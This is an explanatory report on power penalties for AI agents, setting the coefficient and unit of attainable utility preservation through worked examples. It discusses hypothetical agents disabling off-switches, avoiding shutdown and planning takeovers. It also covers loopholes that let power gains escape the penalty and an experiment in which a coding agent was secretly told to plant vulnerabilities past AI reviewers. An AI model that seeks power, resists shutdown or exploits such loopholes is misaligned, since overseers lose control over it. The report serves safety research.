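# How strong must a penalty on an AI agent's power be? Setting its coefficient and its unit

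## What a power penalty is and which numbers have to be set

A power penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's reward for actions that change how much the agent could achieve afterwards. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score called the reward. Designers often get that score wrong. They can correct it after they see the agent misbehave, but by then a factory robot may have broken expensive equipment, or an agent may have made itself impossible to correct. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore proposed to reward an agent for its task and penalize it for changes in its ability to pursue other goals. This method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has since grown into a family of penalties.

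How much a power penalty restrains an agent depends on two numbers, a coefficient and a unit. The coefficient sets how heavily a change in power is penalized, and the unit is what the change is divided by to make it a ratio. Both draw on a few ideas from reinforcement learning.

### Reward, value and discounting

Suppose a robot at a bench can pack one parcel per time step and earns a reward of 1 for each parcel. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands and which tools it holds. The robot's actions include packing, waiting and fetching a tool. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "always pack".

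Designers make later reward count for less by multiplying it by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a parcel packed now counts as 1, a parcel packed at the next step as 0.9, and the one after that as 0.81. Packing one parcel per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At γ = 0.996, the default in the *Conservative Agency* experiments, the same run would add up to 250, so a lasting advantage counts for far more when γ is closer to 1.

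The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent collects from that state onwards. A state's attainable value is its value under the best possible policy, which is the most the agent could get from there. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the reward for the current step plus γ times the value of the state the action leads to.

Now suppose a faster packing machine is within the robot's reach on this step only, and would let it earn 1.2 per step permanently. The robot's attainable value would then be 12.

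| Action | Reward this step | Attainable value afterwards | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Pack a parcel | 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Fetch the machine | 0 | 12 | 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |

The best action is to fetch the machine, even though the robot gives up a parcel by doing so and the reward function doesn't include machines.

### Why almost any goal gains from power

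The machine is a small example of a more general pattern. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reviews the things usually thought to help with nearly every goal: staying in operation, resources, information, and better reasoning. For example, an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off. Most of these advantages are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general.

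Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this sense exact. They average a state's attainable value over many possible reward functions, after two adjustments:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [attainable value of s − reward at s]

The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

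Turner and colleagues used this definition to prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal in certain environments. Suppose one action leads to a set of futures that the agent can reach in no other way, and this set contains a relabelled copy of every future that a second action offers. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better not to run straight into a ghost, whether or not they resemble the game's usual score. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, and "most" refers to the number of ways to shuffle rewards, not to how likely designers are to choose each one.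 The researchers only conjecture that capable agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner's broader conjecture, called catastrophic convergence, gives the reason for penalizing power at all. He conjectures that the best way to pursue an unaligned goal tends to end in catastrophe because power is useful for reaching the goal. A goal is unaligned, roughly, if its best pursuit is not what people want. Turner allows for exceptions. Some unaligned goals are best served by doing nothing. An agent might also value harm for its own sake, or mismanage a power grid and so trigger a nuclear war, without seeking power. But if the conjecture is broadly right, designers could prevent the worst outcomes without writing down human values, by making sure the agent doesn't benefit from gaining power. If it is wrong, a penalty on power leaves other routes to catastrophe open, however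 large the penalty is.

Philosophers dispute the basis for the conjecture. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Most people find money useful, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. He also objects to the counting argument. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless, interconnected states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering the network, so either the danger has an easy remedy or the number of available states is a poor guide to behaviour. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful by default, but thinks it often predicts little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for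 agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

That last qualification matters here because a power penalty is meant for just such agents. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) similarly finds that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of an agent's possible settings leads to power-seeking. Thorstad's objection is still a good reason not to apply these results to any particular AI system without further argument. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward as specifying a trained system's goal, and in his later account, reward shapes behaviour during training. The arithmetic of power penalties therefore best fits an agent that actually plans to maximize penalized reward.

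### The formula and the reference action

All the penalties in the family share one form:

penalized reward = task reward − λ × (change in attainable value relative to the reference action) / unit

The coefficient λ is zero or larger. The reference action is a harmless one, usually doing nothing for one step. In the packing example, attainable value is 10 after waiting and 12 after fetching the machine. With the value after waiting as the unit and λ = 0.5, the charge is

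0.5 × (12 − 10)/10 = 0.1

and fetching the machine must earn more than 0.1 beyond the alternative to be worthwhile. Packing a parcel incurs no charge, because packing and waiting both leave the robot at 10. The machine brings in 0.8 more than packing does (10.8 against 10), so at this price the robot still fetches it. Only above λ = 4 does the charge exceed the gain.

This example measures power by the robot's own task, as a later variant of AUP does (the own-goal penalty). *Conservative Agency* instead uses a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. It adds up the absolute changes in the Q-values for these goals and divides by the sum of their Q-values after doing nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe this ratio as a normalized distance between acting and not acting. Q-values include the reward of the current step, but the packing machine's ratio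 is still 0.2 (1.8 divided by 9). The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small test worlds.

The penalty counts losses of ability as well as gains. Losses are included because the agent may break a tool or block a path that is needed for the goal designers specify later. If the penalty counted only losses, the agent could escape shutdown without being penalized, since escaping makes it better able to achieve nearly everything.

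The choice of reference action determines what counts as a change. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing from the current state onwards, which avoids the problems of two other comparisons. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the comparison is instead with a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been discarded without the robot.

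Doing nothing is not always harmless, however. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes. Or suppose a robot opens a door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes it again. The penalty discourages closing the door, because that changes the outcome compared with doing nothing. A comparison over a single step can also miss delayed effects. Suppose that an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and that the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Waiting gives 249, since the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is 1, but the true difference between staying on and shutdown is 250. One remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each alternative and compare the results.

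The basic form is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) draws on AUP for a penalty that combines the judgements of several overseers, such as smaller models. An adjustable λ sets the weight of this penalty against the main agent's own preferences.

### What to measure, in what unit, at what price

Designers of a power penalty thus have to decide what to measure (which goals, against which reference action), what unit to express the change in, and what coefficient λ to multiply it by. This report is about the unit and the coefficient, and discusses the measure where it affects them. A well-chosen coefficient cannot make up for a bad measure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a chemical plant whose controlling agent is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether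 the waste is oxygen or poison. If λ is high, the plant stands idle; if it is low, the agent may choose the reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, and no value in between solves the problem.

The penalty needs a unit because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 leaves the best policy for each goal the same but makes every change in attainable value 100 times larger. Dividing these changes by a quantity that grows by the same factor cancels the effect. Several quantities could be used as the unit, and they behave differently as an agent becomes more capable.

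The fraction does not rescale the task reward, though. If the packing robot earns 100 per parcel instead of 1, its attainable values become 1,000 and 1,200. The ratio is still 0.2 and the penalty still 0.1, but the machine now brings in 80 more than packing does, so the penalty falls from an eighth of the gain to an eight-hundredth. The coefficient λ is therefore measured in points of task reward, and its value means little until one knows how much reward is at stake. Larger rewards within an agent's reach weaken a fixed penalty in the same way, unless the measured power change grows with them.

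This makes λ hard to set. If it is too low, a dangerous plan can still score highest after the penalty. If it is too high, the penalty outweighs the reward for useful work too, and the agent does nothing. The test worlds in *Conservative Agency* show how abruptly an agent can stop working as λ rises. In most of them the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which also ended the episode and so reduced its attainable value for every auxiliary goal to zero. That change equalled the whole unit, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and above λ = 1 the agent never finished. At small values of λ, side effects appeared in a level where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner.

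Between these failures there may be a safe window, a range of λ that leaves useful plans attractive and catastrophic ones unattractive. Naiff and Goel discuss a task devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. For a penalty to help, some value of λ must make the agent prefer making the strawberries quietly to both seizing power to make them and making none. If the quiet way requires a large gain in power, increasing λ may move the agent straight from the dangerous plan to inaction.

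Commercial interests also affect how strong the penalty is. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner imagined an advanced AI with a knob that sets how much impact its owners permit. He expected competing firms to each turn the knob a little further until one went too far, and gave this as one reason he had become less optimistic about restraining advanced AI this way.

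## Choosing the unit in which power is measured

Turner has proposed three units for the power penalty since 2018: the effect of one tiny act, the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing, and the value it loses by waiting one step.

The unit affects how large the penalties are relative to the task reward, and how a penalty in one situation compares with a penalty in another where the agent has more or less power. It never affects which of the actions open to an agent at a given moment is penalized most, because those actions all share the same unit. If taking over a data centre changes the agent's attainable value a hundred times as much as sending an email does, its penalty is a hundred times as large in any unit.

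### What the unit has to cancel

The zero point of a reward function is as arbitrary as its scale. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c and then adds a constant b at every step. For an agent that runs forever, the best policy stays the same, because the total for every policy changes in the same way. The Q-values become

new Q = c × old Q + b/(1 − γ)

since b at every step adds up to b/(1 − γ). When the penalty subtracts one Q-value from another, the b terms cancel but the factor c remains.

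A good unit therefore scales by the same factor c and does not depend on b. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalized reward stays the same when the unit is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action. Such a unit is built from differences between Q-values, so b cancels in it too.

A unit made of plain Q-values fails the second half of the test. In the packing example, waiting has a Q-value of 9 and fetching the machine 10.8, so the ratio is 1.8/9 = 0.2. If the robot gets one extra point per step whatever it does, both Q-values rise by 10 at γ = 0.9, and the ratio drops to 1.8/19, or about 0.095. The robot has the same options as before, but the penalty is about half as large. If the designer instead takes away 0.9 points per step, waiting has a Q-value of zero and the ratio is undefined.

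The proof also assumes that all auxiliary goals change by the same factor. When their scales differ, the goal with the largest rewards dominates the total. Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 1,000 after waiting, and destroys half of its ability to pursue the smaller one. The ratio is 5/1,010, or about 0.5 per cent. If both goals had been worth 10, the ratio would have been 5/20, or 25 per cent. Turner and colleagues drew all their auxiliary rewards from between 0 and 1, which kept the goals comparable.

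The choice of unit for power does not rescale the task reward. Turner and colleagues' rule is that a designer who multiplies the task reward by c must also multiply λ by c. Their default of λ = 0.67 for a goal worth 1 point corresponds to λ = 67 for a goal worth 100 points.

### The effect of making one paperclip

Turner's first unit, in his 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, was the effect of a deliberately trivial act. Designers build a device that makes one paperclip, with a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. At every time step the agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its attainable values. This estimate is the unit, called ImpactUnit, and the agent scores a plan as follows:

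score = task utility − (sum of the changes caused by the plan's actions)/(N × ImpactUnit)

Task utility is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to the whole course of events. The coefficient λ is set to 1/N, where N is the agent's impact budget, measured in paperclips. Since doing nothing never scores below 0, the agent never chooses a plan whose effects add up to more than N units. With N = 100, a plan with effects of 30 units loses 0.3, while a plan with effects of 150 units loses 1.5, which is more than any task could add. Penalties for past actions keep counting until a long fixed period ends (a hundred years in Turner's example), so the agent can't get around the budget by making many small plans.

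Turner thought people would find it nearly impossible to work out a sensible absolute size for a permitted change. Comparing every action with a known, harmless one, such as making a paperclip, avoids that calculation. The unit also adjusts to how far ahead the agent looks, because a longer horizon changes the measured effect of the harmless action along with those of other actions. Turner suspected that the ratios between these effects would stay about right, but he didn't prove it.

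If the trivial act used to set the unit happened to have a large effect, the unit would be inflated and every other action would look small. To prevent this, Turner took the smallest non-zero effect among 50 similar acts, repeated this at every step, and kept the smallest value found. This is meant to keep the unit no larger than the effect of making a paperclip. He added a further penalty on any action that the agent expects to raise the unit.

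These precautions can make the penalty stricter than intended. A running minimum can fall but never rise, so if a single estimate out of thousands is ten times too low, a budget of N = 100 allows only a tenth of what the designers intended from then on, and useful plans may exceed it. Very small effects are also hard to estimate accurately. In its full form, the 2018 penalty covers every computable utility function, which no real agent could evaluate. Turner also noted that the scaling might not cover actions with delayed effects, because he based the unit on the immediate effect of making a paperclip to isolate the resources it uses up.

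Using the paperclip as the unit also leaves the harder part of the problem, choosing N, unsolved. Nobody knows beforehand how many paperclips' worth of change a useful job requires, or how few would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The total attainable value after doing nothing

For their experiments, Turner and colleagues replaced the tiny act with a unit they call SCALE:

SCALE = sum, over all auxiliary goals, of the Q-value of doing nothing

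This unit is computed from Q-values that the agent already has to learn for the penalty, so it needs no paperclip machine and no estimate of a very small effect. SCALE also makes the ratio easy to interpret, since 0.1 is a ten per cent change in what the agent could achieve, summed over its auxiliary goals. Losing all ability to achieve those goals gives a ratio of 1 in any environment and with any set of positive auxiliary rewards, which is why λ = 1 marked the same limit in levels with different layouts and randomly generated goals.

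The auxiliary rewards must be positive, because otherwise the sum could be zero or negative. This makes SCALE sensitive to the constant b. If a designer adds 9 to every auxiliary reward, so that they range from 9 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, every goal's best policy stays the same but the penalty becomes much weaker.

SCALE also treats gains differently depending on where the agent starts. An agent whose attainable value rises from 2 to 20 has a ratio of 9. But if no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, attainable value can't go above 100, so an agent that starts at 50 can reach a ratio of at most 1. The limit is 0.11 for an agent that starts at 90 and 0.01 for one that starts at 99. The agents that start closest to the maximum therefore get the smallest penalty for reaching it.

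### From equation 1 to equation 5

In 2020 Turner tried to adapt AUP to agents far more capable than people. He revised the penalty over five numbered equations, changing its unit in the process.

| Equation | Change in power | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absolute change in the Q-value for one auxiliary goal | Q-value of waiting, for that goal |
| 2 | The same, with the agent's own task as the goal | Q-value of waiting, for the task |
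| 3 | Absolute change in attainable value after the action, leaving out the current step's reward | Q-value of waiting, for the task |
| 4 | As in equation 3 | Attainable value now, minus the Q-value of waiting |
| 5 | As in equation 4, but counting increases only | Attainable value now, minus the Q-value of waiting |

Equation 1 is ordinary AUP with a single auxiliary goal, such as staying switched on. Turner worried that a very capable agent might find ways to gain power over people without measurably improving its ability to survive. Equation 2 therefore measures the agent's ability at its own task, an idea he had already raised in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Adding a constant to the task reward has no effect when the auxiliary goals are separate from the task, but when the task is also the measured goal, the constant enters the denominator and changes the unit, and so the penalty.

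Equation 3 removes the penalty on the reward the agent earns in the current step. Equation 4 changes the unit, and Turner gave two reasons for the change.

One problem is that equal gains in attainable value may take very unequal amounts of power. Suppose attainable value runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most any agent could achieve. Turner thought an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. If the penalty is the gain divided by the starting value, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the harmless step and only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, an eighth as much, for the step designers most want to prevent.

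Turner's other reason comes from the debate over boxing, which means confining an AI to an isolated computer. He took that debate to show that a box barely lowers what a superintelligent agent could attain, presumably because its best plan includes getting out. He asked whether anything short of switching such an agent off would change its attainable value much. If nothing would, every ratio based on total value will be close to zero, and a penalty built on them will hardly restrain the agent.

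Turner's answer was to divide by what the agent gives up when it does nothing for one step:

penalty = λ × (increase in attainable value, compared with waiting) / (attainable value now − Q-value of waiting)

If the action brings no increase, the penalty is zero. Turner calls the denominator the disadvantage of inaction, meaning the value lost by waiting. Any constant added to the reward cancels, because the denominator is a difference between two values for the same goal. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so this unit passes the test that SCALE fails.

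### One step of an errand, in both units

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and its only reward is several steps away. Its attainable value now is 100. Waiting delays the reward by one step, so the Q-value of waiting is 0.99 × 100 = 99, which is 1 less than the current attainable value. The best action brings the reward one step closer and raises attainable value to 100/0.99, or about 101.01.

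| Action | Attainable value afterwards | Compared with waiting | Charge under equation 3 | Charge under equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best step | 101.01 | +1.01 | 0.0102λ | 1.01λ |
| Take a step half as useful | 100.5 | +0.5 | 0.005λ | 0.5λ |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move away from the reward | 99 | −1 | 0.0101λ | 0 |

The penalty on the best step is about 0.01λ when the unit is the Q-value of waiting and about λ when the unit is the value lost by waiting. A coefficient chosen for one equation would be wrong by a factor of about a hundred in the other.

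The penalty of about λ doesn't depend on the particular numbers. When neither the best action nor waiting earns any reward in the current step, the attainable value now is γ times the value after acting, and the Q-value of waiting is γ times the value after waiting. The denominator is then γ times the numerator, so the penalty is λ/γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 1.01λ, whether the state's value is 100 or a million. Turner wanted a penalty like this, which doesn't vanish when shifts in attainable value are small compared with the total.

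The packing robot gives the same result. Fetching the machine raises attainable value by 2 compared with waiting, and waiting loses 10.8 − 9 = 1.8, so the penalty is 2λ/1.8 ≈ 1.11λ instead of 0.2λ. The robot now leaves the machine alone when the coefficient is above 0.72, rather than above 4. Packing a parcel still incurs no penalty.

### When the unit is zero or close to it

If doing nothing is already the best action, the agent loses no reward by waiting. The denominator in equation 5 is then zero, and under Turner's rule the agent does nothing.

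A denominator just above zero causes more trouble. Turner describes the penalty under equation 5 as generally no larger than λ. More exactly, it is at most λ/γ as long as the action earns at least as much in the current step as waiting would. The penalty can be far larger when an agent gives up reward now to earn more later. Suppose a solar plant earns 1 per step while the agent controlling it does nothing, so that at γ = 0.99 waiting has a Q-value of 100. A one-off upgrade would earn nothing in the current step but raise attainable value afterwards from 100 to 101.1. The upgrade has a Q-value of 0.99 × 101.1 = 100.09, and the unit is the difference between the two Q-values, only 0.09. Dividing the increase of 1.1 by this unit gives a penalty of about 12λ for a one per cent improvement. Under equation 3 the penalty would be 0.011λ.

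ImpactUnit can also be zero. In that case, *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01. Task utility never exceeds 1, so the agent stays idle. Designers can take it offline if it signals that it has entered this mode. Turner applied the rule to an imaginary agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. Such an agent could undo anything, so making a paperclip would change none of its attainable values, the unit would be zero, and the agent would do nothing. He conceded that this result is trivial and that little can be inferred from it about how such agents behave in general.

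### Paying for ordinary progress

Most useful tasks take more than one step. An agent rewarded for making paperclips may first have to move its arm towards the wire, which puts it in a better position to make paperclips than waiting would. Equation 5 imposes a penalty of about λ for that movement and another for each further step until the reward arrives. If the errand in the example takes nine such steps before a tenth earns the reward, the penalties total about 8.7λ after discounting, compared with about 0.09λ under equation 3.

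The agent can still carry out plans, because it maximizes its total over time and so will accept penalties now for a larger reward later. With λ = 1, for example, it will readily accept a penalty of 8.7 for an errand with a reward of 100. Turner made this point in reply to readers who concluded that the agent might never do anything that takes planning. However, the penalty follows the number of steps more closely than the amount of power gained. Turner's own trial of equation 5 showed this in one small test world, where completing the level added no penalty and the whole penalty came from taking the best route to the goal.

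Some critics doubted that the idea behind equation 5 makes sense. Optimizing for something over time means taking steps now that allow better results later, which is hard to distinguish from becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner answered with the example of a manager who orders a factory to produce many paperclips but forbids any increase in production capacity. Staff could still plan ahead and prevent breakdowns. The critics asked whether staff could also repair broken machines, lengthen working hours, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. The manager's order is clear only because people have a rough idea of what counts as capacity, and attainable value for the task doesn't include that idea.

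Turner later agreed with much of this. He explained that he wanted an agent to use the resources it has and be penalized heavily for acquiring more, like a hiker who starts at 1,050 feet and may walk only on land between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Equation 5 doesn't express that, because it penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective. He came to think that penalizing the average gain across many goals creates more sensible incentives than penalizing the gain for the agent's own task, though he still hoped someone would find a good way to do the latter.

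A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose the agent from the errand example has 30 goals, including its own, each with an attainable value of 100. A step of the errand helps with only one of them, while a takeover doubles the attainable value of every goal to 200. The takeover may be possible only now, or the agent may be able to do it just as well at the next step.

| Step | Own goal, divided by Q-value of waiting | Own goal, divided by cost of waiting | 30 goals, divided by total Q-value of waiting | 30 goals, divided by total cost of waiting |
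|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of the errand | 0.01λ | 1.01λ | 0.0003λ | 0.034λ |
| Takeover, one-off chance | 1.01λ | 1.01λ | 1.01λ | 1.01λ |
| Takeover, still possible next step | 0.01λ | 1.01λ | 0.01λ | 1.01λ |

If the penalty measures only the agent's own goal and its unit is the loss from waiting, a takeover receives exactly the same penalty as a step of the errand. Dividing by the Q-value of waiting distinguishes them only if the chance to take over is about to disappear. When the agent could also take over at the next step, it loses very little by waiting, so the takeover looks like routine progress. Turner had this weakness in mind when he dropped that unit. Measuring 30 goals makes the penalty for a takeover at least 30 times that for the errand step, whether or not the chance is about to disappear and whichever unit the designer uses. With the loss from waiting as the unit, the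 takeover penalty is about λ in both cases.

The figures assume that routine work doesn't change the agent's attainable value for the other goals, but real work will change it at least slightly. Averaging over goals also brings back the loophole that led Turner to equation 2. An agent could build a device that holds its attainable value for every auxiliary goal constant while it gains power for its own purposes. The measured change would then be close to zero, and so would the penalty in any of these units.

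## Working out how large the coefficient must be

Once designers have chosen a unit, they can work out how large λ must be to deter the agent from a plan. They do this by comparing the plan with doing nothing.

### The break-even coefficient

Suppose a plan earns a total task reward of R, while doing nothing earns R₀. Divide the power change at each step by the unit, add up the results over the whole plan (discounting later steps as usual), and call the total P. Doing nothing has no penalty, because it is the reference action. The agent therefore prefers doing nothing when

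R − λP < R₀

which, as long as P is positive, is the same as

λ > (R − R₀)/P

The right-hand side is the plan's break-even coefficient, which is its extra reward divided by its total penalty before multiplying by λ. If λ is above this value, the plan is not worth taking.

For the packing robot's machine, the break-even coefficient compared with doing nothing is (10.8 − 9)/0.2 = 9. Yet the robot already gives up the machine above λ = 4, because packing parcels is better than waiting. The comparison with doing nothing therefore gives a λ that is certainly large enough, though a smaller one may do. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent having parcels to pack.

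Changing the unit changes the break-even coefficient by as much as it changes the penalty. The ten-step errand with a value of 100 had a total penalty of about 8.7 when the unit was the value lost by waiting, and about 0.09 when it was the Q-value of waiting. Never starting the errand earns nothing, so the agent breaks even when the coefficient times the penalty equals 100, which happens at a coefficient of about 11.5 with the first unit and 1,100 with the second. At λ = 50, an agent using the first unit would abandon the errand, while an agent using the second would lose less than 5 of its 100 points.

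### Three plans and a safe window

In this example, an agent can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or carry out one of three plans. Its task reward is at most 1, and only a takeover earns the full 1.

| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty before λ | Break-even coefficient | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful task | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
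| Larger task | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Takeover | 1.0 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.8 | −1 | −9 |

At λ = 0.01 the agent takes over, at 0.1 it carries out the larger task, and at 0.5 it does nothing. The takeover scores less than doing nothing when λ is above 0.05, and the useful task scores more than doing nothing as long as λ is below 0.4. The safe window is therefore 0.05 to 0.4, although the larger task stops being worthwhile above 0.35.

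With more plans, the lower edge of the window is the highest break-even coefficient among the catastrophic plans, and the upper edge is the highest among the useful ones. A window exists only if some useful plan earns more reward per point of penalty than every catastrophic plan. In the example, the takeover has 20 times the penalty of the useful task but only 2.5 times the reward, so the upper edge is eight times the lower one. If the takeover's penalty were 2 instead of 20, its break-even coefficient would be 0.5, and any λ high enough to rule it out would also rule out both useful tasks.

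The takeover already scores lower than the larger task at a λ somewhat below 0.05, but designers can't rely on this, because the agent may at some point have no useful task available.

### When the penalty exceeds any possible reward

Designers will rarely know the reward of every plan an agent could find. Turner's 2018 proposal avoids this problem by capping task utility at 1. Its action-invalidation theorem states that the agent will not choose an action if even the best plan starting with it has a lower expected score, after penalties, than doing nothing. The agent therefore never takes an action whose scaled penalty (with λ included) is greater than 1. Later actions can't offset that penalty, because every penalty is an absolute value and so can't be negative.

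Turner applied this to an agent in a row of three squares, with one auxiliary goal for standing in each square. Each goal is worth 1 if the agent can reach it and 0 if someone has switched the agent off. The agent expects a person to switch it off with a probability of 95 per cent, so disabling the switch would raise its attainable value for every goal by 0.95. With an ImpactUnit of 0.5 and a budget of N = 1, which means λ = 1, the scaled penalty is

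0.95/0.5 = 1.9

and the agent leaves the switch alone, whatever its task is.

With the same settings, an agent rewarded for painting a square paints it. This makes one of its four auxiliary goals, an unpainted square, unattainable. The average change is 0.25, so the scaled penalty is 0.5, which is less than the reward of 1.

If the designers of the first agent had chosen N = 2, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch would have been 0.95, and the theorem would no longer rule out disabling it. The penalty also depends on how likely the agent thinks shutdown is. If it puts the probability at only 0.1 per cent, the scaled penalty at N = 1 falls to 0.002, far below 1. The agent still has no reason to disable the switch, because doing so adds at most 0.001 to its expected utility, which is less than the penalty. The general limit of 1 can't settle this case, but the break-even coefficient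 can, because it compares the penalty with the actual gain.

In the three-plan example, the general limit gives the right threshold for the takeover, 1/20 = 0.05, because the takeover earns the full reward of 1. For the larger task it gives 1/2 = 0.5, but that task already stops being worthwhile at 0.35.

### The largest advantage divided by the smallest penalty

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati prove a more general bound in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. At each decision, the main agent proposes several actions and scores them by its own preferences, and overseers score the same actions. An action's penalty is the total absolute difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a designated safe action, such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati leave out the unit because they adjust the coefficient λ anyway.

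The bound uses two quantities:

- B is the largest advantage, in the main agent's own scores, that any proposed action has over the safe action in any situation.
- κ (kappa) is the smallest penalty on any harmful action in any situation.

If κ is greater than zero, the agent never chooses a harmful action as long as

λ ≥ B/κ

A harmful action gains at most B over the safe action and loses at least λκ, so its net advantage is at most B − λκ. When λ is at least B/κ, this is zero or less, so the agent chooses the safe action, given that it settles ties in favour of safety.

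If choosing one of the three plans counts as a single decision, B is 1, κ is 20 and the bound B/κ is 0.05. This equals the takeover's break-even coefficient because the takeover has the largest advantage and is the only harmful plan. If there were a second catastrophic plan with a reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 8, its break-even coefficient would be 0.0375, so λ = 0.05 would still be enough. But κ would fall to 8 and the bound would rise to 1/8 = 0.125, because it would divide the takeover's advantage by the second plan's penalty. Harmless actions also count towards B, even though the proof needs only the largest advantage among harmful ones. Designers who know more about the individual plans can therefore often use a smaller λ than B/κ.

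The bound covers every situation the agent might be in, which can make it much stricter. Suppose the takeover consists of 20 steps, each with a penalty of 1, and the reward of 1 comes at the end. Ignoring discounting, the break-even coefficient is 0.05 at the beginning, 0.1 halfway through, when a penalty of only 10 remains, and 1 before the last step. At λ = 0.06 the agent would never start the takeover, but it would complete it if its owners had put it halfway there by giving it new access rights. Counting past penalties against later plans wouldn't prevent this, because the agent incurred no penalties for the first half. To rule out even the last step, λ must be at least 1, but the useful task is worthwhile only when λ is below 0.4.

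### A cap on reward and a floor under the penalty

To use either result, designers need a cap on the reward advantage and a floor under the penalty for every catastrophe.

The cap is easier to establish because designers write the reward function and can limit its range. In one experiment by Overman and Bayati, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues, using between 1 and 12 rounds of tool calls per patch. A patch's score was its number of rounds divided by 12. The safe choice was the patch with the smallest budget. It scored at least 1/12 and no patch could score above 1, so B could not exceed 11/12, or about 0.92.

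The floor on λ depended on scores from ten reviewers, each a smaller AI model. In half of the issues, on average, the agent was secretly instructed to put a security vulnerability into its most thorough patch. Reviewers scored each patch from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the scores by 10. If all ten reviewers rate a vulnerable patch one point below the safe one, its penalty is 1, and λ = 0.92 is enough to exclude it. If only one reviewer does and the others score the two patches equally, the penalty is 0.1 and λ must be about 9.2. If every reviewer scores them equally, the penalty is zero, and no λ will exclude the vulnerable patch as long as its score before the penalty is higher than the safe patch's. Reviewers could easily miss the vulnerabilities, which were designed to look like plausible programming choices.

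A floor for power penalties is harder to justify because κ is a minimum, so designers have to be right about the least penalized catastrophe the agent could find, even if no one has thought of it. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may know of long-term effects that people can't foresee, so designers may believe a setting is safe when it isn't. They also warn that the safe range may be unstable. The penalty can be tiny even for an obvious takeover. In the earlier example of a takeover that could wait a step, the ratio was about 0.01, so with rewards capped at 1, the penalty would need λ = 100.

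The next table shows how errors in the two estimates change the required λ in the three-plan example. The useful task remains worthwhile only if λ is below 0.4.

| What designers got wrong | B | κ | Required λ | Does the useful task survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | Yes |
| A takeover earns four times as much | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | Yes |
| A takeover has a quarter of the penalty | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | Yes |
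| Both of the above | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | No |
| A takeover earns ten times as much | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | No |

Underestimating the reward by a factor of four has the same effect as overestimating the penalty by a factor of four. If designers set λ at 0.2 or more, it stays within the safe window after either mistake alone. Making both mistakes multiplies the required λ by sixteen, which leaves no safe window.

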